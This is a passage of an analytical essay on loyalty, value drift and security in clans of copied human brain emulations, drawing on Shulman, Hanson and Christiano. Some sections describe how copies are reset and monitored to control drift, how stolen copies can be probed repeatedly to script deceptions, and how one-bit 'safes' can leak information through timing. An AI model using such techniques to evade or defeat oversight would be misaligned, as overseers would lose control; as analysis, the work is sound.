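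However, a template chosen for her exceptional devotion has more of it to lose. If only one person in 1,000 is as devoted as she is, she is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. With a ten-year correlation of 0.65, people who started at her level would average only 2.0 standard deviations above the mean a decade later, a level that about one person in 45 reaches. Part of their initial devotion would have come from temporary influences, such as a recent war or an inspiring teacher. A saved state helps here because the operator can preserve her at the height of her devotion and start every worker from that moment.

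None of these studies can supply a value for *h*. If one copy in 10,000 suddenly turned against the clan, the correlation for the whole group would barely change, yet such rare cases account for all the disloyalty in the model. To learn how often they occur, an operator would have to run copies for the full length of a working run and test them at the end.

### What a reset throws away

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that a clan organised around one central emulation, with only brief copies, could innovate much less, because he doubts that anyone could easily merge copies who have adapted to different tasks. Without merging, the clan must either discard what its copies have learned or let them diverge. Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that every part of a large mind could easily use. If values are instead mixed up with everything else in a mind, an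 operator can't update an emulation's skills without also changing her values. In later work, Shulman, Finnveden and Riedel accept that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions in this way.

The number of copies makes up for some of what is lost in resets. If a million lawyers each run for five days and one in 10,000 finds a better way to do something, the clan gains 100 discoveries a week, provided each discoverer writes hers down. But no number of five-day runs will produce the judgement that a lawyer develops over five years with the same clients.

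Keeping written records is the easiest way to answer Hanson, but records help only if the worker knows what is worth recording, as the programmers in Ought's relay found. Unlike those programmers, an operator can save a copy's final state before the reset. If a successor can't understand the copy's notes, the operator can restart the saved copy for an hour and ask her. Any drift will still be present, but an hour under supervision gives her little opportunity to act on it.

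The clan could also keep a separate template for each trade, as Bostrom suggests. Training takes little effort per copy when many copies share it, so divergence is the more serious limit. After ten years of separate training, the templates could differ from each other half to three quarters as much as strangers do, and the clan would need a way to settle disputes between the branches.

Merging copies would be the most complete answer to divergence, if it were possible. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, discuss how engineers might join two brains so that each could use the other's knowledge. They estimate that this would take at least millions of connections, based on the 200 to 250 million fibres that join the two halves of a human brain. Current implants for biological brains fall far short of that, but adding a connection between two emulations on the same computer might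 be no different from adding one within a single brain.

Newly connected brains would not understand each other at once, because each brain area learns from experience what the signals from other areas mean. Sotala and Valpola expect the first integration of a brain with an artificial extension to take at least days, and more likely months or years. If merging two lawyers took a similar time, it would not be worthwhile after a 45-day run, but it might be for two templates with ten years of training each. Recently separated copies should merge more easily than strangers, since they still represent most things in the same way. But if both have changed the same connections while learning different jobs, combining the changes could damage both skills.

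Sotala and Valpola also say that nobody knows what kind of merging would leave a mind sane. They think the copies' willingness to be deleted could help, because experimenters could try many methods on them and discard the failures. A superorganism might therefore be the first kind of group to solve Hanson's problem, though this would do terrible harm to the failed copies.

Even successful merging might spread drift. Sotala and Valpola suggest that engineers might copy memories and skills without most of a person's desires, but they leave open how far this is possible. A lawyer's memory of how the firm cheated a client is useful knowledge, but it is also a reason to dislike the firm. If other copies of her receive the memory, they may come to dislike the firm too. Merging can also produce preferences that neither mind had before.

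### Updating the template

Resets stop workers from drifting far, but the template herself has to change. A tax lawyer saved 20 years ago would know nothing of the laws passed since. Suppose the firm has her study for three months every year and makes each year's workers from the updated version. After 20 years she has lived through five more years, even though no worker has run for more than a few days. At the earlier daily risk of one in 10,000, there is about a one-in-six chance that her loyalty has shifted. If it has, every worker the firm then makes from her will share the change.

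The firm could go back to the original saved state and teach her everything at once. This would help if she could skip many of the laws of the past 20 years because they were no longer in force. Otherwise she would need about as much study as before and have about as much opportunity to drift.

A firm that compared each new version of an emulation only with the previous one would miss slow changes. Suppose every update reduces the emulation's loyalty by 0.1 standard deviations, and the firm's tests can detect a fall of 0.3. Each version would pass, yet after ten updates loyalty would be down a full standard deviation. If the firm compared every version with the original saved state, it would notice the change by the third update. Storing the original and running copies of it for a few hours a year would cost almost nothing.

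An old version of an emulation may misjudge her successor because she doesn't know what her successor has learned. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that leaving out some of the facts can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They suggest starting many copies of the old version, presenting the evidence to each in a different order, and letting them compare their conclusions. If a copy's verdict depends on which argument she heard first, the operator learns that the old version's judgement on this subject is unreliable.

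The firm could also train 20 candidates separately from the same saved state. If one has changed for accidental reasons, she will stand out from the rest. This comparison fails when the training itself changes everyone in the same direction, as medical school may do, because the candidates would still agree with one another. The firm could then detect the change only by comparing them with the original.

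Competition makes careful updating harder, because a firm that spends a year testing its new template may lose customers to one that doesn't. Shulman acknowledges that competition could force emulations to adopt changes that make them more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values. If firms choose the most productive copy as each new template, they could therefore push loyalties steadily in one direction, even if experience alone changed each copy's loyalties only at random.

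### When a template gets old

Updating could not continue forever if minds become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, as Hanson expects. In *More than death, fear decay*, he traces this to a general tendency of complex systems, including firms and computer programs, to become harder to change as they adapt. He guesses that copies of freshly scanned young people would eventually have to replace an old emulation. This could happen quickly, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience 200 subjective years in about ten weeks.

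Replacing the template with a young stranger would mean founding a new clan, and the sponsor would have to search and test for loyalty again. A clan could avoid this by retraining an early saved state of its original, but if the sponsor scanned her at 50, there is no younger version of her to use.

Evidence from software suggests that the limit depends on the kind of change. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire pointed out that the Linux operating system and the Apache web server became more flexible over decades of patches. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson replies that such programs last because they keep the same basic architecture and add to it. When a new problem needs a different architecture, programmers usually have to start again. By analogy, the lawyer might absorb new tax rates for centuries, but struggle if other software took over legal research and her job became quite different.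 Her clan would be safest in a stable trade, where it would also need to update her least.

### Could a clan's values last indefinitely?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve complicated values and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. Storing a mind's state is easy because computers can keep several copies of a file and correct any that differ. The risk of an uncorrected error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, so a saved state could stay unchanged for as long as somebody maintained the hardware. But error correction doesn't prevent a running mind from changing its values, because it only ensures that the computer runs the mind accurately.

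To limit that kind of change, they would keep the original minds as judges and restart them whenever a difficult decision came up. For research, they would look for the smallest change to a trusted mind that gave it the necessary skill. Copies who had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. If some argument regularly changed the minds of those who heard it, a sufficiently cautious institution could keep everyone away from it. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology. They conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

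That conclusion is less encouraging for a copy clan than it first appears. The report is mainly about newly designed AI, and it describes human brains as drifting in many unnecessary ways because of such things as hunger, ageing and social pressure. It adds that some of its methods, including frequent resets, would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. It also assumes an institution with no serious rivals, which can safely learn slowly or not at all. Shulman's superorganisms would need to keep their values stable while still competing for hardware. A clan could stop updating its template once it had won, but it would probably lose if it stopped too early.

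Hanson argues from history against stability on a large scale. Successful organisms and organisations often enforce shared values within a brain or a team, but much less across a species or a nation. However, no nation has ever been able to restart its founders, so this history is weak evidence about workers who return to the same saved state every week. It applies better to templates in different trades, who each accumulate their own experience.

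Even a clan that could prevent all change would have to decide which changes to prevent. Suppose an emulated lawyer devoted to fair taxation finds, after three months on a case, that her firm's favourite scheme shifts the burden onto poorer people. Her objection follows from the values she started with, even though it looks like disloyalty. If the firm resets her, the next copy may spend three months reaching the same conclusion. The firm could test whether her values have changed by showing the evidence to a fresh copy. If that copy objects too, the lawyer's values had not changed, and resetting her would protect the firm's plans but harm the cause that made her willing to work for it.

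## Weaknesses that come from shared memories and character

If a clan uses the same saved state for decades to keep its workers loyal, a rival who gets a copy has decades to study them. The tax lawyer's firm can restart her, tempt her in staged situations and delete her afterwards, to find her weaknesses and remove them. Thieves can run the same tests and use what they find against her siblings.

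### Why emulations would fear theft

Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind theft", the unauthorised copying of a mind. A thief might torture or enslave the copy, and might also harm the whole clan by learning the copy's secrets or profiting from training that somebody else paid for. Hanson also expects mind theft to provoke moral outrage and attract charitable efforts, although some emulations would let anyone copy and run them.

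Ordinary emulations would rarely be worth stealing. Hanson argues that when wages barely exceed the cost of hardware, owning slaves brings little profit, because the owner still has to pay for the hardware. A thief would do better to steal an emulation who knows something valuable or works much better than her competitors. A superorganism that has spent years improving one template would therefore be an attractive target for theft.

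A clan might never learn that someone had stolen a copy of its saved state. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to an emulation's computer could erase or change the emulation, and that illicit copying could be undetectable. Chomanski thinks emulations would be less vulnerable if they could get what they need from several independent providers. If a clan kept its saved state with 50 hosts, no single host could delete it. But if thieves had a 1 per cent chance of robbing each host in a given year, the chance that they would steal at least one copy that year would be about 40 per cent.

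The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders usually win in computer security. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, and more destabilising if computing time were easy to steal. A rival who could steal both minds and computing time could question a copy for thousands of hours without paying for the hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because they see some reason to think computers can be made secure. If computers cannot be made secure, openness may make emulation more dangerous.

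### Questioning the same copy again and again

A captor can restart a stolen copy from the same state before each interrogation, so she can't remember earlier attempts and prepare for the next one as a human prisoner could. *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of an emulation and tries a billion different inputs until one gets the response he wants. Far fewer could be enough. If each new approach has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one of 5,000 works is over 99 per cent. If each attempt takes an hour, a thousand machines could try all 5,000 in five hours.

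A captor can also build a deception in stages. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, and at each step only one of ten possible remarks won't make the lawyer suspicious. If he meets her once and guesses, his chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 10 billion. If he has a stolen copy of her, he can save its state after each success and restore it after each failure, so he needs at most 100 attempts.

Once he has a script that works, he can use it on her siblings. It may fail on one who has worked for three days since copying, or who is worrying about another client. To prepare for this, he can give his copies different experiences and keep only the scripts that work on nearly all of them.

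The firm's own staged tests give limited protection, because a captor can run far more trials and needs only one serious weakness that the firm has missed. Suppose the lawyer would betray the firm in one situation in 100,000. The firm would have about a 3 per cent chance of discovering this in 3,000 trials, while a captor who ran a million would almost certainly discover it.

Questioning can also reveal whatever the lawyer knew when the firm saved her state, including passwords and her clients' affairs. She may lie, but her captor can ask the same question in a thousand ways and compare the answers. True memories should agree more often than lies she makes up on the spot. Threatening to delete her is useless because she accepts deletion, but he can threaten to run a million copies of her in pain. Someone devoted to her siblings may find that threat harder to resist than a selfish person would.

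He may not need threats. He could put her in a virtual copy of her own office, pretend to be a sibling, and ask for help with a client's file. The more she trusts her siblings, the more easily this will work.

### When all the guards fail together

Suppose a vault opens only if three guards agree, and a fraudster has a 1 in 10 chance of deceiving each of them. If the guards' mistakes are independent, he will deceive all three about once in 1,000 attempts. If the guards are identical and he approaches them in the same way, he may succeed as often as once in 10, because a trick that deceives one will deceive the others.

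Real copies would fall between these extremes, since each would have had some experiences of her own. Suppose *n* guards respond as one on a fraction *c* of occasions and independently on the rest. If each fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

| How often the guards respond as one | All 3 fail | All 10 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
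| One time in ten | 1 in 92 | 1 in 100 |
| Half the time | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Always | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Even a little similarity between guards removes most of the benefit of having several. If they all respond the same way only a tenth of the time, ten guards are hardly better than three.

Similarity helps, however, when a single failure can cause the harm. Suppose each guard knows the code to the vault, and the fraudster needs only one of them to reveal it. He has a 27 per cent chance of success against three independent guards, but only 10 per cent against three identical ones. A clan could therefore be unusually good at keeping a secret that thousands of its members know, as long as nobody can practise on a stolen copy. A fraudster who has practised is likely to succeed with every guard.

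### The comparison with uniform software

Computer security experts have argued about a similar problem since the early 2000s, when most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues compared this uniformity to growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In a passage quoted in *The Cost of Principle* (2003), they warned that critical infrastructure could be disrupted "in a single blow" unless society depended less on one operating system.

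In *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg replied that attackers go after any popular system. He pointed out that Apple's computers had plenty of viruses when the company's market share was larger, and he thought the real weakness was that computers were so interconnected. His argument shows that switching to another system would not stop attacks. Geer accepted this, saying that a world running only Linux would be just as bad. But Gartenberg's argument doesn't show that one attack would work equally well on several different systems.

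Later measurements suggest that it often would not. Miguel Garcia and colleagues (2011), in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, examined about 15 years of reported security flaws in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations of systems had few flaws in common. Using different systems together should therefore make it harder to attack them all at once.

People working separately can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Emulations of different people would probably also share some weaknesses, such as fear when someone they love is threatened, and would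 share more if they had the same professional training.

Uniform software also lets a company write one fix for a flaw and send it to every machine. A clan would share this advantage. If the firm learns which trick deceived its guards, it can teach one lawyer to recognise the trick, save her state, and start all later guards from that state.

### How copies can recognise each other

Copies cannot check each other's identity by asking about their childhood, as a bank might with a customer, because a stolen copy remembers the same childhood. It also knows any password that the original person memorised before copying. It sounds and jokes exactly like the other copies, so even close friends could not tell it from a copy still working for the clan.

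Hanson nevertheless expects that emulations could usually verify whom they are dealing with. They would want reliable records of when and from whom each copy was made, and he expects wider use of public-key cryptography, which lets a person prove she has a secret without revealing it. The lawyer's machine could hold a private key, a secret number that she never sees, while the clan published a matching public key. A sibling would send a random number, the machine would sign it with the private key, and the sibling would check the signature with the public key. A thief who copied only the lawyer's mind would not have the private key. If he took over the whole machine, he could impersonate her until the clan noticed and cancelled the key.

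The lawyer must also check that her orders come from the firm. She can safely memorise the firm's public key, since it isn't secret, and refuse any order without a valid signature. But a captor who has recorded a genuine exchange can restart her from her state just before it and play the recording back. Asking the firm to sign a number she has just thought of won't protect her. If she restarts from the same state and receives the same inputs, she will think of the same number, and the recorded answer will still be valid.

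Christiano suggests preventing this with a small tamper-resistant device that numbers and signs every input. The emulation's software stops unless the next input carries the right number. The device never uses a number twice, so a captor who restores an earlier snapshot can replay the original inputs but cannot try new ones.

A simpler device would hold two secrets and reveal either one, but never both. Each step of the emulation would use up 100 of these devices. The software converts the next input into a string of 100 ones and zeros, and each digit determines which secret one device must reveal. A different input would produce a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal its other secret, which it cannot do.

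### What a rival can predict

A rival who can run a copy of a negotiator can find out what she will accept. Suppose she is selling a million hours of the clan's work and would take as little as $60 an hour, while the buyer would pay up to $100. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle at $80. But a buyer with a stolen copy could make the copy one offer after another, restarting it each time. If he knew that her limit was between $50 and $100, he could find it to the nearest dollar in about six attempts. He could then offer $60 and save $20 million.

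This works because the lawyer was hoping to hide her real limit. If she would truly refuse anything below $80, the copy will refuse it too, and the buyer will learn that he has to pay at least that much. Being predictable therefore hurts a clan that bluffs, but it can help one that keeps its promises and carries out its threats.

Hanson describes how emulations could get some of this benefit without revealing everything. Two parties each put a short-lived copy in a "safe", where the copies can talk freely but can send out only one bit, such as a yes or no. The buyer's copy could examine the clan's accounts and report only that the price was fair.

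Predictability is more dangerous in a conflict. Suppose the clan has one patrol and two warehouses, and a rival can attack only one. If the patrol's commander chooses at random which warehouse to guard, the rival will run into the patrol half the time. But if she makes the choice in her head, a rival who has stolen a copy of her and knows what she has seen since can run the copy to learn her choice, then always attack the other warehouse. She should use a random number from outside her mind, generated after the theft.

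*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explores whether nature protects biological people from this sort of prediction. Quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state, and Aaronson conjectures that this may make it impossible to copy a living brain well enough to predict it. An emulation on an ordinary digital computer would have no such protection, though a thief's predictions would become less accurate as the working copy had experiences the thief didn't know about.

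### One mistake in every copy

A clan can also seriously harm itself without any enemy. Suppose the lawyer misunderstood a tax rule during her training. Every copy will give the same wrong advice, and a copy who checks a sibling's work will probably approve it.

Mistakes shared by all the copies are much harder to insure against than independent ones. Suppose a firm has a million clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of receiving bad advice that costs $10,000 to put right. If the mistakes are independent, the firm can expect about 1,000 claims a year, costing $10 million, and the total will vary little. If the mistakes all come from the template, the firm will have no claims in most years, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million claims at once, costing $10 billion. The average yearly cost is the same, but the shared mistake could bankrupt both the firm and its insurer.

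Asking more copies for an opinion helps less than asking more independent experts. Suppose each copy's estimate of a company's value is typically wrong by 10 per cent, and half the variance in that error comes from assumptions all the copies share. Averaging the estimates of ten copies reduces the typical error to about 7.4 per cent, and averaging a thousand only to 7.1 per cent. Averaging the estimates of a thousand equally accurate independent experts would reduce it to 0.3 per cent.

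### Defences and their costs

Keeping keys outside the lawyer's memory takes few resources and makes her harder to impersonate, but it doesn't hide her character from a thief. To hide it, the clan would have to stop him from running the stolen copy as he likes. Christiano proposes "obfuscation", which scrambles a program so that people can run it but cannot read it or usefully alter it. With present methods, this would slow an emulation down by a factor of roughly ten billion. He thinks that combining it with less computationally demanding kinds of encryption might eventually reduce the factor to 2, but that 10 or 10,000 is also plausible. Without obfuscation, a one-hour copy produces three times as much as an ordinary emulation. If only the copy were obfuscated, a twofold slowdown would reduce this to one and a half times as much, and a tenfold slowdown to less than a third as much.

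Numbering every input would also interfere with how a clan works, because Christiano's device is meant to stop anyone from starting a thousand workers from one saved state, or resetting them every week, without permission. His scheme lets an emulation authorise new copies, each tied to its own device, but the clan would need a trusted office to approve them in huge numbers. A thief who took over that office could make as many copies as he liked. Encryption also cannot protect an unencrypted snapshot that somebody has already stolen. Christiano would destroy any unprotected copies of himself, but a clan that wants to check its template for value drift has good reason to keep its original saved state.

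The clan could limit what a thief learns by giving workers their secrets only after copying. Each lawyer would then know only her own client's secrets. But she would have to spend part of her run reading the file, which is a serious loss of time for a one-hour copy. The firm would also lose much of the benefit of preparing one lawyer for a case and then copying her, because a thief who stole the prepared state would get everything she had read.

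Frequently replacing the saved state would outdate stolen passwords and practised scripts, but the firm would have to test each new state. If it replaced the state every day and ran 3,000 one-hour trials each time, testing would add 0.3 per cent to the hardware bill of a firm that used a million hours a day, but 30 per cent for a firm that used 10,000. Most of the lawyer's fears and habits would also carry over to each new state, so a thief could still use much of what he had learned.

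Using guards from different templates addresses this more directly. Suppose a rival has practised on one guard until that guard is certain to fail, but two guards copied from other people each have only a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If their mistakes are independent, all three will fail together in 1 of every 100 attempts on average, whereas three copies of the first guard would fail every time.

The joint inspection teams that Shulman proposes for enforcing treaties would also mix copies from each government's superorganism. Every member would see the same evidence and have her own way to alert the outside world. The teams' messages would be short and public, to prevent members from passing on secrets in code. A rival who wanted to hide a violation would then have to deceive or corrupt members of every lineage.

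Members of a mixed team would lack the shared memories and vocabulary that help copies work together, and they might have different loyalties. The clan would have to find more templates, write more explicit rules, and perhaps do some of the supervising it had hoped to avoid. It would also have more kinds of mind to protect. Mixed teams therefore make most sense for guards who must all agree before a vault opens. If any guard can open the vault alone, each additional template gives a thief another mind to search for weaknesses.

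## How clans would govern themselves in an emulation economy

Hanson's *The Age of Em* offers the most detailed alternative to Shulman's picture. Hanson expects copies to trust their clan more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin. But he also expects them to work for firms that hire from many clans, and to remain bound by contracts they accepted before copying. Teams drawn from several clans would be an awkward precaution for a superorganism, but he expects them to be ordinary in an emulation economy.

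Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent overall, according to a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. In the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he told Andy Fitch that these assumptions include little regulation, an economy that has settled down after the transition, and emulations that are hard to modify. The last assumption matters most for clans, because an operator who could edit loyalties directly would not need many of the institutions Hanson describes.

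### A thousand clans

Once sponsors have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of hardware costs. Most of those wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Everyone would know each of these clans by a single name, such as "John", and their members would discriminate against rarer clans. If a trillion emulations existed and nearly all belonged to these clans, the average clan would have almost a billion members.

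Hanson expects clans to borrow money, accept legal liability, bargain over wages, buy goods and act in politics as single units. This makes sense when many members last only a day, because a lender can still collect a debt from the clan after the copy who borrowed the money has been deleted. A clan also has good reason to negotiate wages for all its members together, because identical workers who bid against each other would soon drive their wages down to the cost of their hardware. Competition from other clans limits how much it can charge. If the second-best clan produces 95 per cent as much as the best on the same hardware, an employer will pay the best clan only about 5 per cent more.

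Slate Star Codex describes how copies might pool their retirement savings and draw lots, with all but the winner being deleted. Suppose 1,000 copies have saved $10 each, investments earn 1 per cent a year, and running one copy at human speed costs $100 a year. Each copy could live on its own ten cents a year at a thousandth of human speed, or the pooled savings could pay for one copy to run at full speed indefinitely. The total amount of experience is the same, but the winner can keep up with friends who still work. The copies could agree to this without being devoted to one another, because each has the same chance of winning and the clan can enforce the result.

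In Hanson's account, clans stay united by avoiding situations in which members argue or compete. A clan might put forward only one member for a promotion, or refuse to supply lawyers to both sides of a tax dispute. He also suggests that relationships would be simpler if each social group included no more than one member of any clan. These habits would preserve trust, but they would also prevent some of the arguments in which one copy might notice another's mistake.

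Hanson thinks that emulations who feel secure in their clan will identify more with their job, their team and the people they work with. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, firms would combine members of whichever clans worked best together and then copy whole teams that succeeded. In jobs that need huge numbers of workers, Hanson expects the members of a team to start together, socialise mostly with each other, and end or retire together. A lawyer copied with her team would remember years of work with colleagues from other clans, and might feel closer to them than to a clan member who moved to another city a decade ago. If the members of any group became willing to die for each other, that group could well be a team drawn from several clans.

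### How a clan would decide

A clan of a billion people cannot settle much by discussion, even if they seldom disagree. Hanson expects managers to run faster than the people they manage, and expects speeds to cluster in classes, each about eight times faster than the one below. A leader one class above her clan has about eight hours to think for each of theirs, and the extra hardware costs the clan almost nothing per member. Talking to members is awkward, though, because half an hour of conversation at their speed takes about four hours of her time unless they speed up to match her.

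She also ages faster, living ten years in 15 months of clan time. By then, on the earlier estimates for human personality, she would differ from an unchanged copy of herself about half as much as two strangers differ from each other. The clan would have to either replace her regularly with a fresher copy and lose her experience, or accept a leader who is no longer very like its members.

Hanson also expects competition to favour people who are good at governing their own kind. A domineering founder can do well today by hiring patient subordinates, but a clan made from her would have none. Its members must be able to give orders to copies of themselves and take orders from them. Wanting the same result isn't enough, as the quarrelling twins in Loh and Elliott's experiment showed. Before choosing a template, a sponsor could test for this ability by putting 20 copies in an office, appointing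 one as manager by lot, and watching how the others behaved.

For important choices, Hanson suggests *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would follow from each option. Suppose the lawyer's clan must decide whether to train its members in tax or patent law, and judges the result by next year's income per member. It opens one market for each option. In both, people trade an asset that pays more if that income is higher, but the trades count only if the clan chooses that market's option. If prices imply an income of $57,000 under tax law and $62,000 under patent law, the clan chooses patent law and cancels the trades in the tax law market. A year later, it pays holders of the patent law asset according to actual income. Anyone who thinks $62,000 is too high can sell, and will profit if they are right, so people with useful information have a reason to trade on it.

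Hanson thinks competitive clans and cities might commit themselves to following such markets, measuring success by profit or long-term influence. Members would then have to agree on the measure, but they would not have to trust a leader's judgement. The clan should let outsiders trade, because its own members share the same blind spots and might all overrate patent law. Prices can also mislead the clan, because they can reflect what a choice would reveal as well as what it would cause. If traders believe the clan will choose patent law only after hearing privately that demand is rising, the patent price will include that good news and exaggerate the benefit of switching.

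Slate Star Codex points out that Hanson often predicts future institutions by assuming that competition will make people adopt efficient ones, and that he has promoted prediction markets for decades. Both are fair reasons to treat decision markets more as a proposal than a forecast. Fast leaders are a safer prediction, because any organisation that can rent more hardware can run its leaders faster.

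### Spurs in positions of trust

An investigator who searches private records for crimes usually learns and remembers a great deal unrelated to any crime. In Hanson's solution, a police officer makes a copy of herself, called a spur, who enters a sealed system containing a firm's accounts and messages. The spur may read everything, but she may send the officer only a report of a legal violation, or word that she found none. The operator then deletes the spur, along with all she learned about the firm's plans and its employees' private lives. Hanson expects spurs to protect privacy in auditing and counselling too.

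Inspections of this kind would take little hardware. If everyone ran at the same speed, inspecting each emulation for an hour a year would need one extra machine for every 8,760. Shulman considers far closer supervision, with perhaps one loyal copy for every other resident. But his treaty inspectors rely on the same principle as Hanson's police, since regular resets would stop them from taking a country's secrets home.

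False accusations are a more serious problem, since deleting the spur removes the only witness to how she reached her conclusion. If one firm in 1,000 is cheating, and spurs catch every cheat but wrongly accuse one honest firm in 100, they will make about ten false reports for each true one. Requiring a second spur to confirm each report would change this to about ten true reports for each false one, if the spurs' mistakes were independent. But a second copy of the same officer would probably make the same mistake, so the confirming spur should come from another clan. A court could also keep the first spur's final state in a sealed archive and question her on appeal. Hanson expects archived copies to help courts establish what someone knew and intended. But keeping this copy would also preserve the private information that deletion was meant to destroy.

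Hanson's "safe", the device that would let a buyer check a clan's accounts, could also let a leader justify a decision without revealing her evidence. Suppose a clan's leader wants to move its lawyers to another city because she has learned that their main client is about to fail. If she says so publicly, the client will fail at once. A safe could let a sceptical member check her reasons without making them public.

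1. The leader and the member each make a spur, and load both into a sealed computer that neither of them controls.
2. The leader's spur shows the member's spur the evidence and answers her questions.
3. At an agreed time, the member's spur sends out one bit, meaning either "you would agree" or "you would not".
4. The computer deletes both spurs.

The member can trust the answer because it comes from her spur, who shared her opinions and interests an hour ago. The leader's secret stays hidden because a one-bit answer is too short to describe it. Bribing the spur would be difficult, since the spur can take nothing out of the safe. Hanson thinks rulers could use safes to reassure wary citizens, which is one reason he expects strong central rulers to be more practical among emulations.

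Repeated use would weaken the protection, because the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility out of about a million. The timing of an answer can also carry information. A spur free to reply at any second of an hour could convey nearly 12 extra bits. Both parties should therefore agree in advance when the spur will reply and limit the number of questions.

The leader's spur could also show forged documents, and the member's spur cannot make enquiries outside. A safe therefore works best for evidence that the member's spur can check on the spot, such as accounts with a bank's digital signature. She must also be willing to spend her last hour checking carefully for someone else's benefit. A purely selfish spur would have no reason to do this, so even Hanson's institutions depend on some loyalty between a copy and her original.

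### Nepotism and coalitions

Trust within clans makes safes and spurs useful, but it also tempts members to favour one another at other people's expense. Hanson thinks emulations will need strong policies against such nepotism. Having clans own shares in the firms where their members work only partly solves the problem. Suppose a manager can give another John a job that pays $20 a day more than he could earn elsewhere. If the clan owns a fifth of the firm, it bears a fifth of the loss from hiring the wrong person, so the clan as a whole gains as long as the appointment costs the firm less than $100 a day. With a 5 per cent stake, the limit rises to $400.

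Nepotism could also make professional advice less reliable. An expert who reviews a building designed by her own clan has a reason to approve it, and outsiders may not know enough to see when she is wrong. Hanson therefore expects emulations to rely less on abstract experts. They would probably have to depend more on measured results, which take longer to get.

If every emulation had one vote in city elections, a clan could win by making a million copies the night before. Hanson considers votes weighted by speed more workable, although officials would have to monitor everyone's speed intrusively. A clan's votes would then rise with the hardware it used, so it would gain nothing by making many slow copies, but a rich clan could still gain votes by renting more machines.

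Hanson also fears that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate firms and cities. For example, three clans with equal votes, the Johns, the Marys and the Lis, might have to divide a budget of $900. The Johns and the Marys can outvote the Lis and take $450 each. The Lis can then offer the Marys $500 to change sides and keep $400 for themselves. The Johns, left with nothing, can offer the Lis $450 and keep the other $450. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by changing it. Each change disrupts whatever depended on the last agreement, and all three clans spend resources on lobbying.

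Human politics has the same problem, but most people belong to several overlapping groups, so a coalition that exploits one group usually harms some of its own supporters. An emulation belongs to only one clan, but working on a mixed team could give her friends in others, which is another reason for a city to encourage such teams. A city could also reduce lobbying by giving officials fewer decisions to make. Hanson proposes *combinatorial auctions*, in which bidders state what they would pay for whole packages, such as computer space together with cooling and fast connections. The city accepts the combination of bids with the highest total value.

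### The historical case against strong clans

In *Cooperate or Specialize*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that societies often do better by giving up some cooperation. Farming families who intermarried and worked together for generations had strong reasons to help one another. Industrial economies needed people to change jobs, move to cities and deal fairly with strangers, so these clans had to be weakened. Copies have even stronger reasons to cooperate than relatives do, so Hanson expects copy clans to do more harm by favoring their own members and matching people poorly to jobs. He predicts that firms and cities will avoid depending heavily on any one clan.

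Overcoming Bias' *Beware Extended Family* collects some of the evidence for this argument. In one study it quotes, the economists Alberto Alesina and Paola Giuliano found that strong family ties are correlated with less trust in strangers, less willingness to move and lower national income, but also with slightly greater happiness and better health. Poverty may strengthen family ties as well as result from them, because people who cannot rely on a bank or a welfare system need their relatives more.

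In *The Clan and the Corporation* (2015), Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini explain how two societies can settle into different ways of cooperating. Over the last thousand years, people in China cooperated mainly through clans, whose members traced their descent from a common ancestor. Europeans relied more on corporations, which here include self-governing towns and other associations whose members need not be related. Greif and Tabellini argue that people feel moral obligations towards the groups they identify with, so those groups need less effort to enforce their rules. This gives them an advantage in organising joint projects, and successful projects strengthen members' loyalty. A society that starts with strong clans or strong corporations therefore tends to keep relying on them.

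Their theory supports Shulman's claim that loyalty reduces the need for enforcement, but it also suggests that starting conditions matter as much as efficiency. The first emulations would probably inherit today's courts, companies and city governments, which favours Hanson's mixed economy. A government that staffed all its offices with copies of one template might have the opposite effect.

Chinese history also suggests that loyalty can serve leaders at members' expense. *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture* compares counties during two episodes under Mao. In 1955 and 1956, the government made farmers surrender their livestock for little compensation, and areas with strong clans lost far fewer animals. But in the famine of 1959 to 1961, areas with stronger clans had higher death rates. The study attributes the contrast partly to elites using kinship as a means of control. A copy clan with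 a fast leader and a billion trusting members could be similarly good at carrying out a policy, including a disastrous one.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Farming clans were inflexible partly because their wealth was in land, which kept people in one place. A copy clan would live on wages, and it could send a million members to another city electronically or train new copies for a different trade. Its main disadvantage would be its limited range of talents.

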